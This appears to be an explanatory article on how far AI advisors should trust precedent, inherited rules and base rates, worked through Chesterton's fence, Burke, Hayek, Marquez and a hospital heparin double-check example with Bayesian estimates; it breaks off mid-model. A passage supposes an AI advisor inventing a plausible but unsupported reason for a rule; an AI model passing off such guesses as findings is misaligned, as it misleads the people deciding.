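# How much weight AI advisors should give precedent and inherited practice during rapid change

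## Chesterton's fence and the question for AI advisors

Chesterton's fence is the principle that one should not remove a rule until one knows why somebody put it there. It is named after a passage the English writer G. K. Chesterton published in 1929. The principle now also applies to AI advisors, which recommend decisions or supply the analysis for them while a person or an institution decides. People and institutions ask these systems whether to keep an old rule, follow an earlier decision or trust a historical average, and people disagree about how much weight the advisors should give the past. Some hold that practices which have lasted carry knowledge nobody can fully state, so an advisor should not discard what it does not understand. Others answer that conditions change too fast for that knowledge to stay reliable.

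Suppose a hospital requires two nurses to check every dose of intravenous heparin, a blood thinner that can do serious harm if the dose is wrong. The rule predates most of the staff. Last year the hospital bought scanners that compare the barcodes on the drug's label and the patient's wristband with the prescription. The second check takes a nurse away from other patients for several minutes, and the head of nursing asks an AI advisor whether the hospital can drop it. The written policy gives no reason for the rule.

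Real hospitals have faced much the same choice. Faith Regional Health Services' *Independent Double Check (IDC) Removal for Subcutaneous Insulin Administration* describes how nurses at a 133-bed hospital in Nebraska asked why insulin injections needed a second check. Staff looked up the expert advice, reviewed the other safeguards and the hospital's low number of insulin incidents, and removed the check. A children's hospital in Michigan took longer to question its double-check rule. According to the Children's Hospital Association's *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (2021), teams there completed at least four projects in five years to make nurses follow the rule more closely. The hospital eventually found single checks safer and more efficient.

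### The argument in *The Thing*

The passage opens "The Drift from Domesticity", a chapter of Chesterton's book *The Thing*. A fence stands across a road. One reformer sees no use in it and wants to clear it away. A second, whom Chesterton calls the more intelligent type, refuses and tells him to "go away and think". If the first reformer can come back and explain the fence's use, the second may let him destroy it.

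Chesterton argues that fences do not grow and that sleepwalkers or escaped lunatics are unlikely to have built this one, so someone had a reason for thinking it would do somebody good. Until the reformer knows that reason, he cannot judge whether it was sound. Chesterton adds that if something set up by people like ourselves looks entirely meaningless, we have probably overlooked some side of the question.

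The principle requires reformers to find out why a fence was built before they judge it, but they may still conclude that it should go. A reformer who knows how an institution arose may, Chesterton writes, be able to show that its purposes were bad, that they have become bad since, or that it no longer serves them. He adds that the people best entitled to break a custom are those who understand it. Joan of Arc, in his example, knew why women wore skirts, and so was "most justified in not wearing one". Even the family, which the chapter sets out to defend, needs "considerable correction and reconstruction" in his view.

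Shorter versions of Chesterton's fence tend to omit the second half. The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down* answers a reader who remembered a one-sentence version that John F. Kennedy had copied into a notebook in 1945. The definition on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, also gives only the ban on reform without understanding. An advisor relying on a short version could easily mistake the principle for a preference for old things.

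The full argument also has gaps. It assumes that somebody once had a reason, which is more likely for a fence than for a custom that developed gradually with no author. It sets no limit on the search for that reason, so anyone who followed it literally would keep the fence forever if the records were lost. It puts the whole burden on the person who wants change, although keeping a useless rule also does some harm. Finally, Chesterton switches between the purpose a thing was built to serve and its current use, and these can differ.

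### What the inquiry turns up

The original purpose of the heparin rule is easy to find. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices explains in *Independent Double Checks* that two people working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. It advises hospitals to ask what a given check should catch, and warns against choosing checks simply because staff have always done them. A barcode scanner is more reliable than a second nurse for confirming the right drug, dose and patient, but a second nurse at the bedside may be the best protection against a wrongly programmed infusion pump or a mix-up between lines.

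Heparin given through a pump carries both dangers, and the scanner addresses only one of them. An advisor that assumed the scanner had replaced the second check would have removed the pump check without knowing it existed. The better recommendation is to stop the second reading of the label and keep the second check of the pump and the line.

ISMP reports that many practitioners see the double check mainly as a way to share responsibility. It also lists shared responsibility among the causes of failed checks, because each nurse assumes the other will notice the mistake. A reformer could therefore understand this purpose fully and still reject it.

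Knowing what a rule is for does not show that it works. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), a randomised simulation trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, two nurses checking independently caught 77.7% of planted errors, while nurses checking alone caught 66.3%. Only nurses with at least five years' experience did better with a partner, and the double check added about five minutes to each set of medications.

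On real wards, the check often differs from the one in that trial. *Let me double check or maybe let me not*, from the Australian health research centre PCHSS, describes how Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses treat more than 1,500 children. Of 3,563 required checks, about 1% were truly independent. In 92.5%, the first nurse had "primed" the second, for instance by naming the dose and asking for confirmation. The researchers found no significant link between these checks and fewer errors.

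*Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, 2024) examines a unit that ended its mandatory double checks. Patient Safety Solutions, a hospital safety publication, reports that across 37,968 high-risk doses, double checks brought no fewer medication events or deaths, and took 9.7 minutes on average against 1.94 for a single check. The study covered one unit without random assignment, so it cannot rule out a benefit elsewhere. Still, the simplest way to reconcile it with the trial is that double checks help only when the second person actually checks the dose rather than just signing for it. The hospital may have inherited the second signature after the real checking had stopped.

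### Inherited practice, precedent and base rates

An *inherited practice* is a rule, routine or custom that people follow because earlier people did, whether or not they know the reason for it. The heparin rule is one, and so is a cook's habit of rinsing rice because a grandmother always did.

A *precedent* is an earlier decision used as a reason to decide a similar case the same way. If parents let their sixteen-year-old stay out until ten, a younger sibling can cite that decision when asking for the same curfew at sixteen.

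A *base rate* is how often something happened in a set of similar past cases. If a commuter's train ran late on 6 of the last 20 Fridays, the base rate of a late Friday train is 30%. The set of cases is called the *reference class*, and choosing a different one can change the base rate a great deal. If the railway introduced a new timetable four weeks ago and the train has been late on three of the four Fridays since, counting only those Fridays gives a base rate of 75%, though from far fewer cases.

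The hospital meets this problem when it asks how often a second checker catches an error. ISMP's survey of studies includes two, from 1998 and 2001, that found a catch rate of 95%, but both concerned pharmacy work. In a 2010 simulation of nurses looking for wrong-patient errors, the second nurse caught 15% with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that prompted the nurse to verify the patient's identity. ISMP calculates that a 95% catch rate would cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. By the same arithmetic, a 15% catch rate would cut it only to 8.5%. An advisor that quotes the 95% figure for a bedside check has chosen a poor reference class, perhaps without noticing.

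All of these use the past as a guide to the present case, and all require a judgment that the past cases resemble the present one in the ways that matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* notes that there is no consensus on what rational basis arguments from precedent and analogy have, or even on whether they have one.

### Two kinds of reason for following the past

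One reason to follow an old rule is that people have tried it and the results suggest it works. Other reasons would still hold even if someone proved that the old rule was no better than a new one. People have made plans that depend on it, and fairness requires treating similar cases alike. Sometimes everyone also needs to follow the same rule, whatever it is, such as which side of the road to drive on.

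Courts rely heavily on reasons of this second kind. Schauer (2007), a legal scholar, points out in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* that precedent binds even a decision-maker who thinks the earlier decision was wrong, which is quite different from finding an old case instructive. Edmundson (2008), in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*, describes precedent as a "content-independent reason", meaning that the judge follows the earlier decision regardless of how persuasive its reasoning is. Barzun, a law professor at the University of Virginia, names certainty and formal equality among the values that could justify this practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction between individuals, who mostly consult their past decisions as a guide to what is right, and institutions, which treat past decisions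 as a constraint even when they doubt them.

Although a hospital is an institution, the case for its double check, unlike the case for following a court ruling, is mostly evidential. The other reasons to keep the check are that nurses who move between wards need a single procedure, and that managers have planned shifts on the assumption that a second nurse will be free.

Change weakens these reasons in different ways. Evidence loses value as conditions become less like those in which people gathered it. A record of the errors that second nurses caught before the scanner arrived is a poor guide to how many are left for them to catch now. Reliance weakens less, because the shifts are already drawn up around the rule, however good the scanner is. Reliance mostly calls for notice, and the hospital can give it by naming a date, retraining staff and changing every ward together. Reliance therefore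 often bears more on when and how to change a rule than on whether to change it.

Equal treatment is a weaker reason to follow precedent when the cases are no longer alike, as with patients treated before and after the scanner came. The need for a common rule may even grow during rapid change, since staff who are learning new equipment benefit from a stable procedure. But once most wards have adopted a new procedure, that need is a reason to follow the new one.

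An advisor that lumps these reasons together may discard a rule people depend on because the evidence behind it is old, or defend a useless rule because people are used to it. People's attachment to a rule is, by itself, weak evidence for keeping it. ISMP warns that nurses tend to regard the number of double checks on their own unit as "exactly right", whatever that number is, and calls this status quo bias, a preference for an arrangement only because it is already in place.

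### What is particular to an AI advisor

A human consultant would face most of these difficulties. An AI advisor has some further ones, and one large advantage.

Such advisors commonly run on language models, which learn from text that people wrote in the past. Two-nurse checks have been standard for decades, so many policies and training handouts recommend them, while the 2026 trial is a single paper. Many of those policies were probably copied from one another, so a model that counts each as independent evidence will overrate the practice. A model that cannot search recent literature may have no information about the trial.

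Some of what an advisor needs to know is also never written down. In *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that nurses carried out required double checks for between about half and almost all doses, depending on the setting, and that some deliberately skipped the check when they judged the risk low. They also caution that a documented check may not have been independent. An advisor with access only to the hospital's records would see two signatures and infer two checks. A senior nurse would know that this inference can be wrong, and might also know that the pumps on one ward are an older model whose settings are easy to misread.

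An AI advisor can read decades of incident reports and committee minutes in the time a person needs to read one folder, which makes Chesterton's demand much easier to meet. If the advisor finds no reason for a rule, that is stronger evidence that the rule has no purpose than a reformer's failure to see one at first glance, though only for the kinds of reasons people record. But a language model can also invent a plausible purpose for almost any rule. The head of nursing needs to know whether the advisor found the reason in an old incident report or guessed it, because a guess does not meet Chesterton's demand.

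An AI advisor's mistakes can also affect more hospitals at once. A consultant who misjudges the heparin rule misleads one hospital, while a single AI model may give the same wrong answer to hundreds in the same week.

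## Why the survival of a practice counts as evidence for it

Chesterton asks reformers to find the reason for a rule, but he does not say what to do when nobody can. An older argument is that the rule's age is itself a reason to keep it. People tend to drop practices that fail, so one that has lasted has probably been useful in some way. The strength of this evidence depends on what the practice had to survive.

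### Burke, Hayek and Marquez

The politician Edmund Burke made the argument against the French revolutionaries in his 1790 book *Reflections on the Revolution in France*. He was afraid to let people live by their "own private stock of reason" because he suspected that each person's stock was small. He thought they would do better to draw on the "general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". He called what they would find there prejudice, meaning opinions that people hold without having worked them out for themselves. The longer a prejudice had lasted and the more widely it had prevailed, the more he valued it.

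Burke writes that thinkers who look for the "latent wisdom" in a prejudice "seldom fail" to find it, and that the wise ones then keep the prejudice along with the reason. A habit is ready in an emergency, when someone reasoning from scratch would hesitate. A nurse who always asks a colleague to read the pump settings does not have to decide at four in the morning whether a dose needs checking.

The economist Friedrich Hayek admired Burke but found no systematic theory in his work, and he offers one in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*. In his account, people took up many practices by accident or for unrelated reasons, and the practices lasted because groups that followed them did better than groups that did not, even if nobody knew why. People can also follow rules they cannot state, as small children do when they correctly produce complicated sentences they have never heard. In the standard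 example from anthropology, cooks who did not know about the poison in bitter manioc still carried out the long processing that makes it safe to eat.

Hayek's argument covers customs that developed without an author, which Chesterton's argument handles badly. But Hayek does not defend everything old. In *The Constitution of Liberty* he accepts that people keep some practices long after they have begun to hinder more than help. In *Why I Am Not a Conservative Part 2* he complains that conservatives admire free growth only when it lies in the past. He also rejects attempts to build an ethics on evolution, so he does not think a rule's success settles whether it is right.

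Xavier Marquez, a political theorist, claims much less for old institutions. He developed his view in a series of blog posts, including *On the idea of Tolerable Outcomes (Epistemic Arguments for Conservatism V)* (2010), and traces it to Plato's *Statesman*. In that dialogue, a visitor from Elea argues that a city without a true expert in government should keep its existing laws, even though he assumes they are wrong. Those laws have not yet destroyed the city, but a new law might, because it is close to a random draw when nobody knows which changes would help. Marquez calls this the "not dead yet" criterion. He thinks it works best when people are very unsure what would be an improvement, mistakes could do great harm, and the present arrangement has already survived earlier changes in conditions.

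Kazuma (2017), in *An Epistemic Argument for Conservativism*, a thread on an online philosophy forum, quotes the five steps of the paper that Marquez eventually published:

1. Basic institutions last partly because the people who live under them accept them.
2. People accept them partly because the institutions avoid results that those people find intolerable.
3. What people find intolerable has some connection with what really is intolerable.
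4. So an institution that has lasted has probably avoided intolerable results in many past conditions.
5. That is some evidence that it may avoid them in unknown future conditions too.

The paper limits the argument to institutions with the broadest scope. Marquez writes that it "does not apply to less basic institutions", because people may need much less knowledge to change those. A hospital's heparin double-check rule is much less basic than a constitution, so anyone who wants to defend it by its age needs an argument closer to Burke's or Hayek's.

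The three writers disagree about what it means when someone looks for the reason behind an old rule and finds none. If Burke is right, this should seldom happen with a good rule, so it is evidence against the rule. Hayek would expect it to happen with many good rules. It hardly matters to Marquez's argument, which doesn't assume that the rule is good, only that the alternatives might be much worse.

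### How bad practices disappear

The selection argument depends on bad practices being removed faster than good ones. Suppose some hospitals use two nurses to give heparin, some use one, and some have the pharmacy prepare every dose. Where a method causes harm, staff notice and drop it, or the hospital loses patients and eventually closes. Other hospitals copy the ones that do well. After enough rounds, the methods still in use are better on average than the original mixture, even if nobody has worked out why. Hayek describes both the displacement of unsuccessful groups and the imitation of successful ones, and in *The Constitution of Liberty* he treats imitation as the decisive process.

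The process needs variation. If every hospital adopted the double check in the same year because of the same guideline, nobody can see what would have happened without it. The process also needs feedback. Someone who can change a practice must see its results and be able to connect them to the practice. Finally, the process needs enough time for bad methods to drop out, and conditions that stay similar enough for the results to remain relevant.

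Marquez points out that gradual reform is safe only if something catches the small mistakes, which people who prefer slow change often take for granted. A firm with bad products goes bankrupt without bringing down the rest of the market, and a lawsuit may remove a bad regulation. Without such a filter, small errors pile up and interact in ways nobody foresaw. Plato and Aristotle worried a lot about this drift because the only filter they could see was the destruction of the city. A custom that grew by many small steps is therefore no safer than a designed rule unless something removed the bad steps along the way.

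Law has a better filter than most customs, at least according to Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English chief justice whom Hayek quotes. Hale argued that long experience exposes defects in a law that no council could have foreseen, and that people who met those defects amended the law to fix them. This deliberate repair works much faster than waiting for groups to fail. Hale also thought it reasonable to obey a law whose purpose is unclear, because established laws give people certainty, though that benefit is not evidence that the law works.

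Respect for the past can also weaken the filter. Marquez discusses the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule's objection that a judge who simply defers to earlier decisions adds no information to them. A century of agreement may then reflect the judgment of only the first few judges. Vermeule calls Burke's inherited capital a "depreciating asset" when later generations add nothing to it. So the more strictly courts follow a precedent, the less its long survival shows about whether it was right.

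### What thirty years of survival is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on the argument. Suppose the heparin rule is thirty years old. Leaving its age aside, the head of nursing thinks there is a 0.5 chance that it is useful, meaning that it prevents enough harm to justify the nurses' time. The hospital reviews its rules now and then, so a useful rule has a 0.8 chance of lasting thirty years there and a useless one a 0.4 chance. Then:

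P(useful, given that it lasted) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67

Suppose half of a hundred rules are useful. After thirty years, 40 of the useful rules and 20 of the useless ones remain, so 40 of the 60 surviving rules are useful.

Now suppose nobody at the hospital ever reviews rules. A rule disappears only when a ward closes or someone loses the binder, so useful and useless rules both have a 0.9 chance of lasting. Forty-five of each remain, the probability that a surviving rule is useful stays at 0.5, and a rule's age is no evidence of its usefulness.

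The strength of the evidence depends entirely on the ratio between the two chances, and the number of real reviews affects that ratio more than the number of years does. Three reviews that each keep about 93% of useful rules and 74% of useless ones would produce the 0.8 and 0.4 above. Six such reviews would raise the probability that the rule is useful to 0.8. If only the first review was real and later committees relied on the earlier approval, the probability is about 0.56. An advisor therefore learns little from a policy's date until it also finds out who has examined the policy since.

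The same holds for how widely a practice has spread. Suppose the double check is either useful at five similar hospitals or useless at all of them. If each hospital reviewed it separately and kept it, with the same chances of 0.8 and 0.4, the ratio is 32 to 1 and the probability rises to 0.97. If four of them copied the fifth without reviewing it, the probability stays at 0.67.

These probabilities are all guesses, but the hospital can improve them by counting how many rules in its rule book from thirty years ago have since been dropped. If almost all of them are still in force, including ones that everyone agrees are pointless, a rule's age is almost no evidence that it is useful.

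An AI advisor also has to ask what exactly survived. Marquez points out that the constitutional structure of the United States looks much as it did in the early nineteenth century, but the way it works has changed a great deal. The heparin rule may have changed in a similar way. If its second check is now only a signature, its thirty years of survival are mostly evidence about the signature, not about real checking.

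### Where the filter fails

Some practices last because they benefit the people who could end them. The people who answered Kazuma saw slavery as the obvious case, and one of them wrote that "nothing is intolerable to the helpless". Another participant pointed out that slaves did resist. But a practice can outlast a great deal of resistance from people without power. Defenders of Marquez replied that slavery is not a basic institution in his sense. That answer seems weak for the plantation system of the American South, which organised most of a society.

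Marquez allows reformers to show that a result is intolerable even if the population does not think so, according to passages quoted in the discussion with Agustino and BC. They must also show that no change within the existing institution would fix it, and that some alternative would avoid it while still solving the problems the old institution solved. This lets his argument reach the right conclusion about slavery, but only by setting aside the evidence of survival and judging the institution directly. The third step of his argument is unreliable wherever the people who suffer have no say.

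Hospitals have a mild version of the problem. Many practitioners value the double check because it spreads responsibility, which gives them a motive to defend it whether or not it catches errors. Managers may also cut useful checks that cost money. If a useful check has a 0.6 chance of lasting and a useless one that spreads blame has a 0.9 chance, learning that a check has lasted lowers the probability that it is useful from 0.5 to 0.4.

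A practice can also survive despite harming outsiders. When a rule requires a second nurse to check a dose, that nurse's other patients wait longer, but they never learn why, and no incident report connects the delay with the rule. Hayek's version of the argument is especially vulnerable to this objection because, on his account, successful groups displaced others. A rule that helped one group take its neighbours' land would pass his test, and the neighbours' losses would count as part of its success.

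Sometimes a practice harms the people who follow it and they still do not see the connection. Marquez takes an example from the political scientist Russell Hardin. On the Scottish island of St Kilda, people are thought to have put a mixture of seabird oil and dung on the wound left by cutting a newborn's umbilical cord. Infants commonly died of tetanus soon afterwards. The first known death was in 1798 and the last in 1891, and around the middle of the nineteenth century tetanus killed eight children in ten. By the time anyone understood the cause, the population could no longer recover.

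The argument for caution is much weaker when people can try a change on a small scale and watch what happens. Marquez remarks that the islanders' caution was, perversely, rational by the "not dead yet" argument, since their community could not risk an experiment that made things worse. This concedes too much, because one family could have left the mixture off one child, at little extra risk when most children were dying anyway.

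Rare harms also cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the second check of the pump prevents one death every fifty years. A hospital that drops the check has about an 82% chance of having no such death in the next ten years. If none occurs, it will probably conclude that the check was useless, and other hospitals may then drop it too. Selection cannot preserve a safeguard against an event that most hospitals never see, unless they pool their records.

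Finally, a rule can survive because it is hard to remove. *The Status Quo Outlived Its Status* (2026), a blog post by a security practitioner, describes how this happens in organisations. An incident leads to a rule, which acquires staff, software, a budget and an annual review. When someone proposes to remove it, reviewers ask what could go wrong without it, but nobody asks what it costs to keep. The person who removes a safeguard will take the blame for the next accident, while the benefits of removal are spread thinly across everyone else.

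The post suggests a useful test, which is to ask why the rule exists and see whether the answer mentions a danger or only another rule, such as "it's required for the audit". If it mentions only another rule, that shows the original rule has become hard to remove, but not whether it still prevents anything, because useful rules can end up in audit checklists too.

### When nobody can find the reason

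Chesterton set no limit on how far a reformer must search for a practice's purpose. Critics object that his principle can therefore block any reform, because defenders can always say the reformer has not looked hard enough. Chesterton did want people to look for reasons, whereas the Roman jurist Neratius, whom Hayek cites in *The Constitution of Liberty*, told lawyers not to inquire into the reasons for their institutions, since many settled ones would otherwise fall.

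One reply is to limit the search in advance. The hospital might keep the rule in force for two weeks while someone reads the incident reports from the years around its adoption, asks the pharmacy and the pump manufacturer, and telephones two or three retired nurses. A rule that guards against something deadly deserves a longer search than one about the colour of a form. When the time is up, anyone who wants to keep the rule has to name a harm that it plausibly prevents. *The Status Quo Outlived Its Status* recommends sunset clauses, under which a rule lapses unless somebody renews it. These put the burden on the rule's defenders from the start, and if renewal requires a written reason, the next reformer will have a record of why the rule was kept.

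A search that finds nothing is also evidence. Start from the 0.67 that survival gave the heparin rule. Suppose that, if the rule is useful, a competent searcher has a 0.8 chance of discovering why, and that a searcher never finds a good reason for a useless rule. The chance that the search fails is then 0.2 for a useful rule and 1 for a useless one:

P(useful, given a failed search) = (0.67 × 0.2) / (0.67 × 0.2 + 0.33 × 1) ≈ 0.29

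The failed search outweighs the evidence from the rule's thirty years of survival. It doesn't show that removing the rule is safe, since 0.29 may still be too high for a drug that can kill. But the hospital can now reasonably test a single check on one ward.

Hayek's followers would object to the 0.8. If a practice works even though nobody ever had a reason for it, even an excellent search for the reason will fail. This objection is serious for a custom that grew up over centuries, but much weaker for a hospital policy that some committee wrote and approved within living memory. Even where there is no reason to find, as with some customs, the searcher can look for effects. Nurses sometimes skip the second check, so the hospital can compare doses that were checked twice with doses that were not, allowing for nurses' tendency to skip the check when they think the risk is low.

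### When an AI advisor finds nothing

When an AI advisor finds no reason for a practice, its wider reading may not make that failure count for more than a person's, because reading does not supply facts that nobody recorded. Burke's worry that each person has only a small stock of reason applies less neatly to a system that has learned from the writing of millions, but the "general bank" he wanted people to draw on holds habits as well as books. Hayek also argued that no mind can assemble all the particular facts that are known to some people somewhere.

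So how much a failed search counts depends on what share of good reasons was ever written down. Suppose the advisor finds 95% of the reasons in the files and none that were never written down. Each case in the table starts from 0.67, and the chances are again only illustrative.

| Search | Chance of finding the reason, if the rule is useful | Chance that the rule is useful, if the search fails |
|---|---|---|
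| Experienced person, with files and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| AI advisor, files only, half of good reasons written down | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| AI advisor, files only, a fifth of good reasons written down | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| AI advisor, files plus staff interviews, half written down | 0.78 | 0.31 |

If only a fifth of the reasons are written down, the advisor can read every document and find no reason for the practice, and the estimate will barely change. If interviews uncover 60% of the unwritten reasons, as in the last row, the advisor's search becomes about as informative as the experienced person's. An advisor that cannot talk to the staff can still write the questions and say who should answer them.

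It is hard to say how many reasons go unrecorded, and there seems to be no published measurement of how often such searches, by people or by AI, miss a reason that existed. *The Status Quo Outlived Its Status* gives a practitioner's impression that reasons are often lost. It calls process "memory without comprehension" because an organisation keeps the rule after forgetting the incident that led to it. The share of reasons that go unrecorded probably varies a lot. Aviation authorities publish long accident reports, while a ward sister who changed a routine after a bad night may have told only the next shift.

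Burke's remark that searchers seldom fail is less reassuring when the searcher is a language model, because it can invent reasons. If an advisor produces a convincing reason for 95% of useful rules and 90% of useless ones, producing one raises the probability that a rule is useful only from 0.67 to 0.68. A reason that no document or person supports should count only if staff can confirm the danger on the ward.

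A hospital can measure how well its advisor finds the purpose of a rule. It picks thirty rules whose reasons it knows, some recorded in the files and some remembered only by long-serving staff, and adds a few rules it knows to be pointless. The advisor then searches for the purpose of each. The results give the hospital its own figures for the table and show how often the advisor invents a reason for a rule that never had one.

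## How change reduces the value of inherited practice

The heparin rule lasted thirty years on wards without barcode scanners. The weight that record should still get depends on how fast the conditions behind the rule change and when somebody last checked them.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, argued against outdated rules in an 1897 lecture, *The Path of the Law*. He found it "revolting" to have no better reason for a rule than that judges laid it down in the time of Henry IV, and worse still when the grounds for the rule "have vanished long since" and people follow it out of blind imitation.

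One of Holmes's examples is an English rule that anyone who materially altered a written contract lost the right to enforce it, even without meaning to cheat. The rule made sense for a bond, because early law treated the sealed parchment as the contract itself, and a creditor who could not produce it in its original form had nothing to enforce. About a century before Holmes's lecture, the English judge Lord Kenyon, who did not understand this history, saw no reason to treat other contracts differently. Lawyers later invented what Holmes calls "absurd and unreal grounds of policy" to explain the wider rule.

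Holmes still wants lawyers to study history. He compares an old rule to a dragon. Once it is out of its cave, people can count its teeth and claws, and then kill it or tame it. He also accepts that people must take most rules on trust, since life is too short to examine them all. Chesterton would agree with most of this, but he requires the reformer to explain a rule before removing it, while Holmes wants those who keep a rule to be ready to name the end it serves and say why that end is desirable.

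### Precedents as capital that wears out

Holmes does not say how quickly the grounds for a rule vanish. Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, tried to measure it. They treat the precedents in a field of law as a stock of capital, like a factory's machines, which supplies information about what courts will punish or compensate. A precedent does not wear out physically, but it becomes less informative as circumstances change. A ruling on a collision between two horse-drawn wagons loses some of its value when people drive cars. In symbols,

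L(t) = I(t−1) + (1 − δ) × L(t−1)

where L is the stock of precedents, I is the number that courts added in the previous year, and δ is the share of its value that the old stock loses each year.

To estimate δ, they sampled 658 federal appeals court decisions from 1974 and 1975 and recorded the age of the cases they cited. They then compared the number of citations to each past year's opinions with the number of opinions written that year. If opinions from 1944 attract far fewer citations apiece than those from 1974, the difference measures how much value the older ones have lost.

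Most rates fall between 2% and 7% a year, but some fields are well outside that range. The table lists the rates for precedents from courts other than the Supreme Court, along with the half-lives and thirty-year figures calculated from them.

| Field | Loss per year | Years to lose half | Left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common law (torts, contracts, admiralty) | 4.2% | 16–17 | 28% |
| Economic regulation, including labour | 6.2% | 11 | 16% |
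| Labour law alone | 11.8% | 6 | 3% |
| Civil rights | 33.1% | 2 | almost nothing |

The civil rights figure comes from only 43 decisions, in a field where new law was accumulating quickly, so the exact number is not very reliable. The spread between fields is more useful. An advisor that applied the same discount to all old cases would give too little weight to contract precedents and far too much to civil rights precedents.

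Landes and Posner also expected broad precedents to last longer than narrow ones. For example, changes in how people travel can make a ruling that railroads must station flagmen at certain crossings obsolete but leave a general principle of liability for accidents intact. They assumed that Supreme Court rulings are broader than those of other courts, and Supreme Court precedents lost value more slowly in 13 of 16 comparisons. This result fits their expectation, although they didn't measure the breadth of each ruling directly.

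Black and Spriggs (2013), in *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, estimated a faster decline. They found that between a Supreme Court precedent's first and twentieth years, citations to it fall by about 81% in the Supreme Court and 85% in the appeals courts. That is equivalent to a steady loss of 8% to 10% a year, at least twice the rate in the 1976 paper. Part of the gap may come from the method. If citations drop steeply at first and slowly afterwards, the average annual decline over the century of cases that Landes and Posner used will be lower.

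Citations are an imperfect measure of whether a precedent still fits. An old case may lose citations because judges cite a newer one that repeats its rule, even though the rule still applies. A precedent can also be so clear that nobody litigates the point again. Landes and Posner call this a "superprecedent" and think it is rare. The measured rates therefore probably overstate how fast the rules go out of date.

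Law also replaces obsolete precedents through litigation, and most hospitals have no similar process. When old cases no longer settle a question, the two sides of a dispute are more likely to predict different outcomes, so more disputes go to court and the judgments supply new precedents. Landes and Posner found that fields of law where precedents depreciated faster also produced new ones faster relative to their stock, although they had only 21 observations and call the result preliminary. An obsolete double check rarely starts such a dispute, so it can stay in hospital policy for years, taking up a few minutes each time it is performed.

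### The chance that a practice still fits

Let u be the chance in any one year that conditions change so that a practice stops being the right one. If that chance is the same every year, and the practice fitted at the start, the chance that it still fits after n years is

(1 − u)^n

If u, the yearly chance that a practice stops fitting, is 1%, the practice has a 0.74 chance of still fitting after thirty years. At u = 10%, the chance is 0.04. Thirty years of age is therefore a mild reason to doubt a practice at the lower rate and a nearly conclusive one at the higher rate, so people who disagree about whether to trust an old practice often disagree about u.

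u should be estimated for the conditions a particular practice depends on, so the general pace of change in medicine does not give its value for the heparin rule. Scanners and their software change every few years, and pumps somewhat less often. Nurses have always been tired at four in the morning and probably always will be. If the yearly chance of a relevant change is 10% for the way staff confirm labels, 4% for pumps and 0.5% for human tiredness, the chances that these conditions still hold after thirty years are 0.04, 0.29 and 0.86 respectively.

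A practice that depends on several conditions is more likely to lose its value than any single condition is to fail. The second check of the pump, for example, is worth doing only if tired people still enter wrong settings and the pump still accepts them. If the two conditions change independently, the chance that both still hold is 0.29 × 0.86, or about 0.25.

That calculation counts the years since the hospital adopted the rule, but it should usually count the years since somebody last confirmed that the practice worked. If the pharmacy tested the pumps five years ago and found that a second check still caught wrong settings, the chance that both conditions hold today is about 0.80. A thirty-year-old rule that was tested recently can be safer to follow than an eight-year-old rule that nobody has examined since its adoption. An annual signature on an audit form does not count as confirmation,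 because the person signing has learned nothing about the pumps.

A confirmation also renews the evidence only for what it tested. The 2026 simulation trial of double checks provides recent evidence about how people perform, but the hospital still has to find out whether its own pumps now reject a tenfold overdose.

The formula is for conditions that nobody has observed. The head of nursing does not need to estimate the chance that scanners have arrived, because the hospital bought them last year. Before an AI advisor discounts a practice for its age, it should list the conditions the practice depends on and find out which ones someone can check. A call to the pump manufacturer is often more useful than a careful estimate of u.

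### Why age can also count in a practice's favour

In the argument so far, age has only reduced the chance that a practice still fits. But people often expect older things to last longer, for example that a book in print for a century will outlast this year's bestseller. This pattern, in which a thing's expected remaining life grows with its age, is called the Lindy effect.

The two ideas are compatible because practices differ in durability. The fragile ones drop out early, so those that have lasted tend to be more durable. If every practice had the same u, a practice that fitted yesterday would have the same prospects whatever its age.

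In a hypothetical group of 100 practices, half have a 1% chance of ceasing to fit each year (u) and half have a 10% chance, but nobody can tell which is which. A new practice from this group has a 0.63 chance of still fitting in ten years. After thirty years, about 37 of the durable practices still fit, but only 2 of the fragile ones do. A practice that has demonstrably worked for thirty years is therefore very probably durable, and its chance of fitting for ten more is 0.87.

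Because of the word "demonstrably", the calculation counts only practices that still work, not every practice still on record. The effect therefore depends on the same filter as the argument from survival.

The value of inherited practice also depends on future shocks being similar in kind to past ones. Over thirty years, the heparin rule may have survived new drugs, new staff, two new buildings and several reorganisations. That is decent evidence that it can withstand another reorganisation, but much weaker evidence that it can withstand the arrival of scanners, because none of those earlier changes put a machine at the bedside that could do part of the second nurse's job.

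Suppose there is an even chance that, after a break of this kind, what made a practice durable before has no bearing on how it fares now. The ten-year figure for the old practice then drops from 0.87 to 0.75. If this is certain, the figure drops to 0.63, the same as for a new practice. Both lower figures assume that the practice still fitted just after the break, but a sharp break may already have made it wrong.

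An advisor can therefore ask what kinds of change a practice has already come through. The arrival of scanners somewhat resembles the hospital's earlier move from paper charts to electronic ones, so a double check that proved useful both before and after that move has stronger evidence behind it than one that has only worked with paper.

### Copiers and investigators

Most hospitals copy other hospitals' rules, which takes less effort than testing their own. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, used a simple model to show that a group whose members can easily copy others does not necessarily do better than a group without that option. Some individuals in the model investigate for themselves, which takes effort. Others copy someone from the previous round with little or no effort, but risk picking up a behaviour that is out of date.

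Suppose the right procedure is worth 1 to a hospital and an outdated one is worth 0. Investigating always finds the right procedure but subtracts 0.3, so a hospital that investigates ends up with 0.7. Copying subtracts nothing. The chance that the right procedure changes, u, is 10% per round.

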